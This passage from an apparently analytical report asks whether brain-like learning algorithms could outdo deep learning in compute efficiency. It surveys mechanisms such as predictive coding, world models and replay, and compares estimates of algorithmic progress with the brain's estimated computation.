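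Others expect that developers will have to repeat some of evolution's work. *Bio Anchors* summarises Yudkowsky's view that the compute needed for training lies somewhere between that of evolution and that of a human childhood, and that new methods will move AI towards the childhood end. The LessWrong critic from the previous section thinks that people could rediscover some innate drives, such as curiosity, fairly easily, but that AI would have to use some compute to relearn the more finely tuned ones.

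Even if nobody has to repeat evolution's search, people still have to find the design some other way. Zador hopes neuroscience will help. Convolutional networks, which greatly improved computer vision, are a good precedent. Their wiring pattern was partly inspired by the visual cortex, so their inventors benefited from an evolved design without having to repeat the search. Zador expects detailed maps of the cortex to provide more ideas of this kind. Cotra doubted in 2020 that researchers could soon produce anything as compact as a genome. They would have to understand how genes build a brain, or invent something equally good without that understanding, and she thought that if an easy shortcut existed, someone would already have found it.

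Automated search has a weaker record so far. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) notes that programs that imitate brain evolution are not yet a systematic way to discover powerful network designs. Shuvaev and colleagues did better by using gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, instead of random mutation, but they compressed solutions to tasks that ordinary networks could already learn.

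The amount of computation needed is a serious obstacle for any search that relies on full-size tests. If testing one design takes a human lifetime of computation at the middle value, GPT-6 Astra's training compute would be enough for about 900 tests. A million tests would take 10³⁰ FLOP, about a thousand times as much as training GPT-6 Astra took. Researchers could try many more designs if small, short tests reliably showed which ones would work at full size. But they are looking for the ability to keep learning for years, which a short test may not reveal.

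## What might make the brain's learning efficient?

Nobody has a complete account of the cortex's learning algorithm. Researchers have proposed mechanisms that might make it efficient and have built several into machines. Byrnes's argument depends on a mechanism that saves computation, not only data or energy.

### Very large networks trained on little data

The brain has far more connections than a language model and learns from far less data. The writer Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that this combination is why people generalise so well. On this view, today's networks are too small for what they have to learn, so they memorise facts and rely on statistical shortcuts. A far larger network, trained in the right way on a small and varied set of texts, could learn the rules underlying those texts.

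The idea builds on an effect called grokking. A small network learning arithmetic first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. If training continues long enough, the network sometimes starts to solve the new ones too, because it has found a general method. Gwern would try to cause this with a high learning rate, meaning large adjustments to the parameters at each step. These would "catapult" the network out of a solution based on memorising. The rate would then fall to let the network refine its new solution, and rise again for the next cycle.

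Gwern points to human parallels. People forget most of their childhood, and some people with extraordinary memories struggle with abstraction. Kim Peek, who memorised thousands of books, could not explain many common proverbs. These parallels are weak evidence because they have many other possible explanations.

The proposal might save computation as well as data, depending on how often the network has to reread its texts. Gwern has in mind more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, trained on about 100 million words. With 10¹⁴ parameters and 1.3 × 10⁸ tokens, one pass takes

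6 × 10¹⁴ × 1.3 × 10⁸ ≈ 8 × 10²² FLOP,

or a 250th of GPT-4's training compute. Twelve passes would use about as much as a human lifetime at the middle value. But 960 passes, the number in *q0*, would use almost four times as much as GPT-4. Gwern also expects training to need many steps in sequence, which a bigger cluster can't speed up much.

Nobody had tried anything like this when Gwern last revised the essay in May 2025. The essay describes essentially no research on language models above 10 trillion parameters. Gwern rates the hypothesis "unlikely". The nearest experiments, by Kim and colleagues and in the Slowrun challenge, used models with at most 1.8 billion parameters. Gwern cites their results as consistent with the idea.

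Patel objects that under existing scaling laws, even a very large network could save only about tenfold in data. Gwern answers that those laws describe a different way of training. Researchers could test this inexpensively by training small models on arithmetic, holding out the hardest 0.1% of problems, and checking whether models trained with the new method improve faster on those. If the method only lowered the error by a fixed proportion, it would not put the models on a different scaling curve.

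### Sparse activity

Spiking neural networks imitate the way most of the brain's neurons are silent at any moment. Each artificial neuron adds its inputs to a running total that gradually decays, and sends a spike only when the total crosses a threshold. On a chip designed for spikes, the silent parts of the network would use little energy.

Spiking networks are hard to train because a neuron either spikes or doesn't. A tiny change to a connection usually makes no difference to the output, so the standard training method can't calculate which way to adjust it. Engineers get around this by treating the neuron's response as smooth during training. According to a survey by Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a spiking network called Spikformer reached 74.81% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. A later one, QKFormer,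 reached 85.65% with about 65 million parameters, an accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks of similar size.

Networks with sparse spiking can work on a serious image benchmark, but they still learn by a version of the standard method, and nothing in the results suggests that they need less data. They are also poorly suited to graphics chips, which are fast only on dense blocks of numbers.

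Language models save computation through a much coarser kind of sparsity. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few large blocks of the network. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them per token, so each token takes roughly an eighteenth of the computation the full network would need. This works on ordinary chips because each block is itself full of numbers to multiply. It resembles the brain only loosely, and because AI companies already use it, it can't be the missing advantage Byrnes has in mind.

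### Learning without backpropagation

Nearly all of today's neural networks learn by backpropagation. The computer measures the error in the network's answer, then works backwards from the last layer to the first, using the result for each layer to calculate how the one before it contributed to the error. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, explains why few neuroscientists think the brain does this. The error would have to travel backwards through connections exactly as strong as the forward ones, but synapses generally carry signals one way. Each correction would also depend on the output of the whole network.

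A local learning rule adjusts a connection between neurons using only nearby information. The oldest, proposed by Donald Hebb in 1949, strengthens a connection when the neurons it joins are active together. According to *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026), such rules could, on suitable hardware, let every layer learn at once and reduce data movement on the chip, which might save energy. Neither effect by itself reduces the number of operations.

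Purely local rules have worked only on small problems. A spiking network with 6,400 main neurons, which adjusted each connection based on the timing of the spikes on either side, classified handwritten digits with 95% accuracy. Researchers have got further with compromises that still send an error signal back from the output. One of these, feedback alignment, sends the signal through fixed random connections. The network can still learn because its forward connections adapt until the random feedback pushes them in roughly the right direction. On ImageNet, though, the original method reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy. Direct feedback alignment sends the error straight from the output to every layer, so no layer has to wait for another to pass it back.

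In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) improved the direct method by giving each layer a small helper network that learns to imitate all the layers above. The table compares their ImageNet results with others that Al Mubasher and Awad report.

| Method | Network | Accuracy | Backpropagation on the same network |
|---|---|---|---|
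| Weight Mirror | ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Product feedback alignment, better version | ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Direct feedback alignment with helper networks | ViT-Tiny | 66.3% | 73.6% |
| Direct feedback alignment with helper networks | ResNet-32 | 61.3% | 69.2% |
| Direct feedback alignment | ResNet-32 | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| Direct feedback alignment | ViT-Tiny | 0.7% | 73.6% |

The rules that come closest to backpropagation's accuracy also resemble it most. Weight Mirror, for example, adjusts the return connections until they nearly match the forward ones. Even the version with helper networks was not fully local in these tests, because Lin and colleagues divided each network into three parts and used ordinary backpropagation within each.

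In smaller tests, their method made the backward step 2.5 to 4.4 times faster than backpropagation. But they timed only the slowest layer, assuming that all the layers could run at the same time. The helper networks add operations, so the speedup does not reduce total computation.

Of the local learning rules, predictive coding has the best claim to needing less data. During training, the computer fixes the input and the correct output, then lets the activity in between settle until each layer's activity is as consistent as possible with its neighbours'. It changes the connections only after the activity has settled, a principle called prospective configuration.

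*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) illustrates the advantage with a network that has one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, with every connection set to 1. Given an input of 1, both outputs are 1. The correct outputs are −1 and 1, so only the first needs to change. Backpropagation weakens the connection into the hidden unit, and both outputs depend on that connection. The second output therefore starts to move too, at half the speed of the first by the paper's equations, even though it was already right.

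With predictive coding, the hidden unit first settles at ⅓, a compromise between its input and the correct outputs. The second output then moves only 0.4 times as fast as the first. If each layer also has its own suitable learning rate, the second output doesn't move. Learning something new therefore interferes less with what the network has already learned.

Oliviers and colleagues found the largest benefit in networks that are deep and narrow, or already partly trained. Their mathematics covers simplified networks in which each layer only multiplies and adds. They also tested more realistic networks on small photographs and got similar results, but describe this evidence as preliminary.

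The settling takes a lot of computation. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained networks of up to 128 layers, a record for a local rule at the time. The networks reached about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 89% on pictures of clothes, both easy tests. But training used as many settling steps as the network had hidden layers, and accuracy fell with only one step. If each step takes four operations per parameter, two for signals in each direction, a 128-layer network needs more than 80 times as much computation per picture as it would with backpropagation. Innocenti and colleagues left to future work whether the method can save any computation or memory.

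They also proved that in some simplified networks, their version of predictive coding approaches backpropagation as the layers become much wider than the network is deep. The match broke down during training, so the proof may have little bearing on trained networks. But large language models are far wider than they are deep, so predictive coding's advantage in data might be smallest for them.

Results on harder tests are mixed. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) cites versions of predictive coding that matched backpropagation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, but did less well on ImageNet. Mohammadi and Ororbia still described the method as largely confined to shallow networks and simple tests in *Error Highways* (June 2026). They added direct links from the output error to selected layers,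 because the learning signal otherwise fades before it reaches the middle of the network. This also let them train 128 layers, on the same two easy tests.

Al Mubasher and Awad conclude that no strictly local rule has matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet test or at the scale of a GPT model. The brain may use local rules only because of the limits of neurons. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation, has wondered whether it is better than the brain's method. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* quotes his 2023 remark about GPT-4: "So maybe it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us."

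### Planning with a learned model of the world

People can imagine what would happen if they stepped off a kerb without having to try it. A world model, which is a network that predicts the result of each possible action, gives a machine a version of this ability. The machine can use it to plan or to practise. As *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains, the machine needs real experience only to learn the model, and can do its trial and error inside the model.

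This mechanism has the clearest measurements. In the Atari 100k benchmark, a program may take 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 video games. Researchers usually convert the results to a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first program to beat the average human score under these limits. Before each move, it uses its world model to explore a tree of possible futures, mostly along promising branches. The table compares EfficientZero with its successor, *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), and with DQN, an older program that has no world model.

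| Program | Video frames per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 220% | 96% |
| EfficientZero | 400,000 | 194% | 109% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 400,000 | 243% | 129% |

EfficientZero did about as well as DQN with 500 times less data. Very high scores on a few games pull the means far above the medians. EfficientZero beat the human tester on 14 of the games, one fewer than its successor.

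EfficientZero is based on an earlier program, MuZero, which also had a world model but did badly with so little data. MuZero learned its model mainly from rewards and its own estimates of its performance, which provide little information per step. Ye and colleagues also trained the program by comparing its prediction of the next situation with the situation that followed, which gave it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step.

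A second change was that the program no longer had to predict exactly when a reward would arrive. In *Pong*, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will soon lose the point, but hard to predict the exact moment. A third change corrected for old experience that came from a less skilled version of the program.

A world model may save data without saving computation. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports how long two other programs took to learn one game on a single RTX 3090, an older gaming card. With the same two hours of experience, DreamerV3 took 4 to 4.5 hours and DIAMOND took 145 to 150 hours.

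At about 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, those times correspond to roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for DreamerV3 and 2 × 10¹⁹ for DIAMOND. At the middle value, a brain does about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in two hours, so the programs use computation in the same range as a person playing for the same time. That is impressive for programs that start with no knowledge, and it shows that ordinary deep learning can be very efficient on a narrow task.

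This is weaker evidence about general AI, because each of these programs learns one simple game at a time, while a person can also use what they learned from one game in the next. Wang and colleagues extended the approach to simulated robots, and their program beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks overall. It also needed to simulate only half as many possible futures per decision as an earlier method that could handle continuous movements. But nobody has shown that a world model of this kind reduces the compute needed to learn science or engineering.

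The brain may not plan this way either. Gwern doubts that people search large trees of possibilities, because working memory is so small and chess players struggle to calculate even a few lines of play.

### Replay and fast memory

A person can remember a conversation after hearing it once, but takes years to become fluent in a language. A common explanation is that the brain has two memory systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores individual events, and the cortex slowly learns general patterns. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays some of what it has stored, which lets the cortex learn from the same event many times. Replaying old events along with new ones also helps stop new learning from overwriting old knowledge.

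Machines have used a simple form of replay for more than a decade. DQN stored its recent games and repeatedly trained on random samples from them. Later programs also re-evaluate what they have stored. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes how MuZero Reanalyze uses its current model to revisit old games and find better moves than the ones it made at the time. EfficientZero V2 re-estimates how good old positions were, because a much weaker version of the program played those earlier games.

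Replay can make learning much more efficient even without planning. BBF, a 2023 program, trains a fairly large network many times on each stored experience. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) tests a version that combines several estimates of how good each action is. After two hours of play on the game *Alien*, this version scored 1,204.5, better than ordinary BBF's 1,092.4 but far below the human score of 7,128. On a scale where the human scores 100%, it reached about 15% on *Alien* and 16% on *Amidar*.

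Training on a stored example takes about as much computation as training on a new one, so replay reduces the need for new data by using more computation. So did making hundreds of passes through a small set of texts to train the language models.

Language models have something like a fast memory in their prompts and a slow one in their parameters. Most don't transfer anything from one to the other while in use. A method called dynamic evaluation adjusts the model's parameters as it reads. Gwern notes that this can make a small model perform like a much larger one. It takes computing power for training on top of what is needed to run the model, but a brain-like AI that never stopped learning would need that too.

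Sleep might do more than replay memories. On one theory, learning steadily strengthens synapses, which uses energy and encourages memorising, and sleep then weakens all of them together. The closest equivalent in machine learning is weight decay, which engineers can apply during training without taking the network offline.

### Choosing what to learn from

A child can choose some of what it learns from by asking questions and trying things out, whereas a language model doesn't choose the order or content of its main training data. In theory, a learner who chooses well can need far fewer examples. Suppose a learner must find a boundary somewhere between 0 and 1, and each example shows whether one point is above or below it. A learner who always asks about the middle of the remaining range can locate the boundary to within a thousandth in ten questions, while one given random points would need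 about a thousand.

Learning from fewer examples would also take less computation, as long as choosing them didn't take much. But few real-world questions rule out half of all the possibilities. Gwern also doubts that children choose especially well. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and they often seem to act at random when they explore a new game. An adult who planned more carefully would learn faster.

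The best evidence that choosing what to explore matters is that EMPA, the program with built-in knowledge of how games work, failed at many games when it had to explore at random. But that knowledge also made it easy to tell what EMPA still had to find out.

Language models produce some of their own experience during reinforcement learning, but this increases the computation they need. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes it as using a great deal of computation to generate good data. The method works only if the model has some chance of finding a correct solution, so companies still pay experts for initial examples.

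### Innate rewards

A network's loss function, the formula that scores its errors, determines what it learns. In its main phase of training, a language model has only one loss function, which penalises it for failing to predict the next token. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued in an interview with Patel that the brain evolved a good set of loss functions, and that these matter more than its other settings.

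On this view, a baby might have innate signals that reward it for paying attention to faces and voices, satisfying its curiosity or controlling its limbs. Different signals might become important at different ages. Such signals could be compact enough to fit in the genome, and they would save data and computation if they kept the learner from spending effort on details that don't matter.

One puzzle about language models fits this idea. Gwern points out that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, yet people do much better on most practical tasks. People seem to be better at predicting the tokens that matter most. A loss function that counts every token equally does not specifically favor accuracy on those tokens.

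EfficientZero provides some evidence that the choice of loss function matters. Making the program check its predictions of the next situation was essential for learning most of the games from so little data, even though the check added no extra experience. But its designers chose that loss function for engineering reasons and tested it only on games and simulated robots.

Nobody has a list of the brain's reward signals, so nobody has been able to test the full set in a machine. Gwern also argues that the search for complicated innate social behaviours has failed, which, if true, would be a reason to doubt that evolution built in much. It is weaker evidence against simple rewards, because a baby who is merely drawn to faces would still have to learn how to deal with people.

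### How far each mechanism has got

These mechanisms could work better together than alone. EfficientZero, for instance, needed a world model, replay and a better loss function. The table covers only what people have tried so far, and the cortex may also use a principle that nobody has thought of.

| What tests have shown | Mechanism | Largest relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| Saves compute at scale | Coarse sparsity (mixture of experts), which only loosely resembles the brain | Language models with hundreds of billions of parameters |
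| Saves data, often by using more compute | World model with planning | 26 Atari games, two hours of play each, and simulated robots |
| Saves data by using more compute | Replay | Atari games, and language models trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens |
| Could save energy on special chips, with no demonstrated saving in data | Spiking activity | ImageNet, with about 65 million parameters |
| Could save waiting time, with some loss of accuracy | Direct feedback alignment | ImageNet, with small networks |
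| May save data, but untested at scale | Predictive coding | Mostly small networks and simple image tests |
| Untested at scale | Very large networks with high learning rates | None above 10 trillion parameters |
| Untested at scale as a way to save compute | Choosing one's own experience | Simple video games |
| Untested at scale | Innate reward signals | No test of the brain's own set |

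## Is deep learning closing the gap?

Jacob Cannell, who argued that a brain-like AI would need about a thousand GPUs for its memory, thinks ordinary deep learning already uses computation roughly as well as the brain does. If so, copying the brain's algorithm would save very little computation. In Cannell's model, the ability of a brain or an artificial network depends mainly on the total number of operations it performs while learning, provided it has a reasonably efficient design and enough memory for its data. Cannell expects most successful brains and networks to meet both conditions, since animals with wasteful brains need more food and companies with wasteful networks spend more money.

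### Brains and machines on one scale

In 2022 Cannell estimated this total for various brains, parts of brains and neural networks, and compared the totals with a rough ranking of their abilities. The table gives some of the estimates.

| Learner | Operations while learning |
|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| Visual cortex of an owl monkey | 10²¹ |
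| CLIP, a network that matches pictures with descriptions | 10²¹ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT, a program that plays *Minecraft* | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Language areas of the human cortex | 10²⁴ |
| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ |

Cannell judges that CLIP sees better than an owl monkey but less well than a person, and that VPT falls between a cat and a raven in ability. On those judgements, CLIP needed about as much computation as the monkey's visual cortex, and VPT needed 2.5 times as much as a raven and 25 times as much as a cat.

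These rankings are a matter of opinion, because most of the networks do one kind of task and animals do many. The scale is also too coarse to show how efficient the brain is. It runs from 10¹¹ operations for a roundworm to 10²⁵ for a person, so the order would look much the same even if brains were a hundred times more efficient than networks, a difference that would matter a great deal to anyone paying for a training run.

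The result for people also depends on how the brain's signals are converted to FLOP. Cannell counts about 10¹⁴ signals a second and multiplies by 100 to convert them to the dense arithmetic that today's networks use. A lifetime then comes to 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the middle value. At the low value, even GPT-3 had used three lifetimes of computation, though it was far less capable than an adult.

Cannell also cites brain-scan studies in which language models and the language areas of the cortex represented words in similar ways. On some tests, a model's internal activity predicted all the brain activity that could be predicted from the text. This suggests that deep learning finds some of the same solutions as the cortex. But learners can reach the same solution after very different amounts of work, and the models had read far more than the people in the scanners.

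Byrnes's rough comparison of GPT-3 with the cortex also slightly favours GPT-3. But it covers only the computation per thought, and Byrnes thinks the brain's advantage is that it needs fewer thoughts to master something.

### What the compute has bought

The newest AI models offer a more direct test. GPT-6 Astra's training run took 90 lifetimes of computation by Cannell's figure, and 900 at the middle value. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, in September 2026 it led an index of general capabilities and had a record score in mathematics, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering. Real work also shows signs of an effect. Contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025, and on about 8% a year later.

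People still pick up new skills in a way that models do not. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach AI models particular skills, such as using a web browser or doing financial modelling in Excel. Patel argues that this effort makes little sense if AI companies are close to having a human-like learner.

So a system trained with 900 lifetimes of computation outperforms most people at mathematics and programming but needs special training for routine office skills. It may learn less efficiently than a person, or much of the computation, like much of the data, may have gone towards breadth. Dividing by 100 again to allow for breadth leaves nine lifetimes at the middle value and about one by Cannell's figure. By that estimate, the brain has little or no advantage in compute.

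Cannell treats computation as a limit on ability, not a guarantee of it. In 2022 he gave a 75% chance of general AI by 2032, so the shortcomings of today's AI systems do not yet refute his model.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Even if the brain is well ahead, deep learning may be catching up. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, leaving hardware aside. Researchers measure each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. A method that reaches the same performance with half the compute has a gain of 2.

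*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) fits a statistical model to historical data and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, and about 22,000-fold in total. It attributes a 7.2-fold gain to the transformer, roughly a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The threefold rate is very uncertain. With updated data, its 95% range runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The method also assumes that all AI companies have equally good software at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, pointed out that this is false and that correcting for it could make the rate up to nine times slower.

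Estimates for more recent years are much higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels of ability, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year for the median level, and 60-fold a year in a weighted average across levels. Scher expected it to fall about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

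These numbers describe how fast developers catch up with abilities that someone has already achieved. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a model called BERT and took 3% of the compute to train, but somebody had to train BERT first. Estimates of progress usually count only the small model's compute, so they make learning look more efficient than it was.

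There is also too little data to fit such lines reliably. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, each year.

Ho reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year once the later stages of training are included, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. He found this rate hard to reconcile with the changes engineers have made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold fall each year implies that the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 are about a million times more efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

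### Improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the missing gains by experiment. They built a small modern transformer, undid improvements such as its method of tracking word order one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

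They then tested the improvements together. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, suggests that a modern transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but they measured a gain of only 7.9 times. Published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as mixture-of-experts models and better data, added less than another factor of 10. At small scale, they could therefore explain a gain of less than 100 times, out of Ho's 22,000.

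The rest appeared when they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes with different amounts of compute. The transformer's lead grew with the size of the training run. Researchers call such an improvement scale-dependent, meaning that its gain changes with the compute used. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 analysis by a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the gain as about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷.

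A gain like this arises whenever one method's scaling curve is steeper than another's. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−a) for the LSTM and C^(−b) for the transformer, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. To match an LSTM trained with C, the transformer needs compute proportional to C^(a/b). Dividing C by that amount gives

gain ∝ C^(1 − a/b).

Forethought's two figures imply an exponent of about a third, so each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain.

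The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers split compute between parameters and data. Until the Chinchilla project of 2022, a widely cited rule gave model sizes that were too large for the amount of training text. This mistake barely increased the compute needed at around 10²⁰ FLOP, but increased it by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of large training runs in 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the sizes that training runs reached each year. In the latest version of their paper, the total gain over the LSTM by 2023 is 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. An earlier version gave 6,930-fold for 2023 and 21,400-fold for 2025.

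The 21,400-fold gain applies only to training runs that grew with the industry. According to Forethought, a developer who had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2017 to 2025 would have gained a factor of only 155. The doubling time would then be 13 months instead of 7, or growth of about 1.9-fold a year. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM, a one-time change. The earlier version of the paper puts progress at this scale at only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

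The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If developers invented nothing new and only trained larger mixture-of-experts transformers every year, their algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM. They would show no improvement relative to an ordinary transformer, provided that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models is the same at every scale. Forethought cites two studies in which that advantage grows with compute, which would make even more of past progress depend on scale.

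The main weakness of this work is how far it extrapolates. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the researchers extended the results to about 10²³ FLOP, an extrapolation Ho calls heroic. The work also can't easily explain why models kept improving during 2025, when training compute grew little. Better data seems a more likely cause.

### Better data or better learners?

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter the pages heavily, pay experts to write new material and have AI models generate more.

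Nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Byrnes suggests how the saving might break down.

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
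| Programs that make better use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Excluding the contribution of hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. The rate at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP happens to be the same, but the causes differ. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the 100-fold saving doesn't include any gain from switching to transformers. Better learning algorithms alone give a saving of about 1.26-fold a year.

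The split is a guess by Byrnes, who has never trained a language model and did not check the numbers in detail. But an experiment published seven months later found a fairly similar split. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han collected a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Using the newest of both gave a gain of about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains.

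The 2019 collection of text contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to predict which pages would help a model most.

The balance may be different in the largest models, which can absorb much more poor text than small ones and still learn from the good parts. Patel and Han also think newer recipes have mattered mainly because they make huge training runs work at all. Their experiment could not detect that benefit because every run was small.

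Better training data can improve a model's benchmark scores without making it a better learner, so the source of the gains matters when comparing models with the brain. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better in recent years at learning from limited data, and thinks developers have mostly given them better and more varied data. If so, the brain's supposed advantage has barely shrunk, even though the compute needed for a given benchmark score has fallen a lot.

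### How long would the gap take to close?

Suppose for the sake of the calculation that Grok 4 is as capable overall as an adult. Its training run took 500 lifetimes of computation at the middle value, so deep learning is 500 times less efficient than the brain. If the compute needed falls by a factor r every year, a gap of size G closes in

ln G ÷ ln r years.

A 500-fold gap takes a little under six years to close at 3-fold a year (ln 500 ÷ ln 3, or 6.2 ÷ 1.1), and almost ten at 1.9-fold. The table also covers the other rates and the gaps implied by the high and low values for the brain's speed.

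| Yearly fall in compute needed | What the rate measures | Years to close a 5-fold gap (high value) | Years to close a 500-fold gap (middle value) | Years to close a 5,000-fold gap (low value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24-fold | Better recipes only (Patel and Han) | 7.5 | 29 | 40 |
| 1.57-fold | Better recipes and data (Patel and Han) | 3.6 | 14 | 19 |
| 1.9-fold | Progress at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP (Forethought) | 2.5 | 10 | 13 |
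| 3-fold | Progress from 2012 to 2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 1.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess in 2026 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 16-fold | Catching up with earlier models (MIRI) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The faster rates help predict how soon an existing ability will become cheap, because distillation and better data both contribute to that, but they are a poor guide to when deep learning will learn as efficiently as a brain. To close that gap, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to achieve what now takes 5 × 10²⁶. Because the size of the run is fixed, gains that come from making runs larger don't count, and closing the gap depends on new ideas. Byrnes estimates that new ideas in the learning algorithm have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, excluding the transformer and its proper tuning. Even a full tenfold gain over that period would be about 30% a year, close to the slowest rate in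 the table, and at that rate a 500-fold gap would take more than two decades to close.

Any of these rates could fall. The 1.9-fold rate depends on a single invention from 2017, and keeping it up would take another of similar importance. Gains from programs that use chips better will reach a limit, because a chip can't run beyond its full capacity and a stored number can't take up less than one bit. Filtering can only improve a fixed stock of web pages so much. If training runs stopped growing, whether for lack of power or because governments capped them, the scale-dependent gains would stop growing too.

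Progress could also speed up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer was only about six times as efficient as the LSTM, and a badly tuned version might have shown no advantage. Such an advantage is much easier to notice in larger experiments. Forethought suggests that today's training runs may also be too small to reveal the best algorithms, so past progress may be a poor guide to what researchers will find at 10³² FLOP. AI could also do some of this research. Ryan Greenblatt points out that automated researchers could improve training data just by testing many versions on small models.

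A brain-like algorithm would break the trend, perhaps abruptly, so years of steady improvements to the transformer are weak evidence about when, or whether, someone will find one.

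## How many human brains' worth of computing already exists?

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle value, those chips can do the arithmetic of about 20 million brains. Anyone who discovered a brain-like algorithm would therefore not have to wait for factories to make the hardware.

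### Counting the chips

Any count is soon out of date, because capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The figure of 20 million dates from May.

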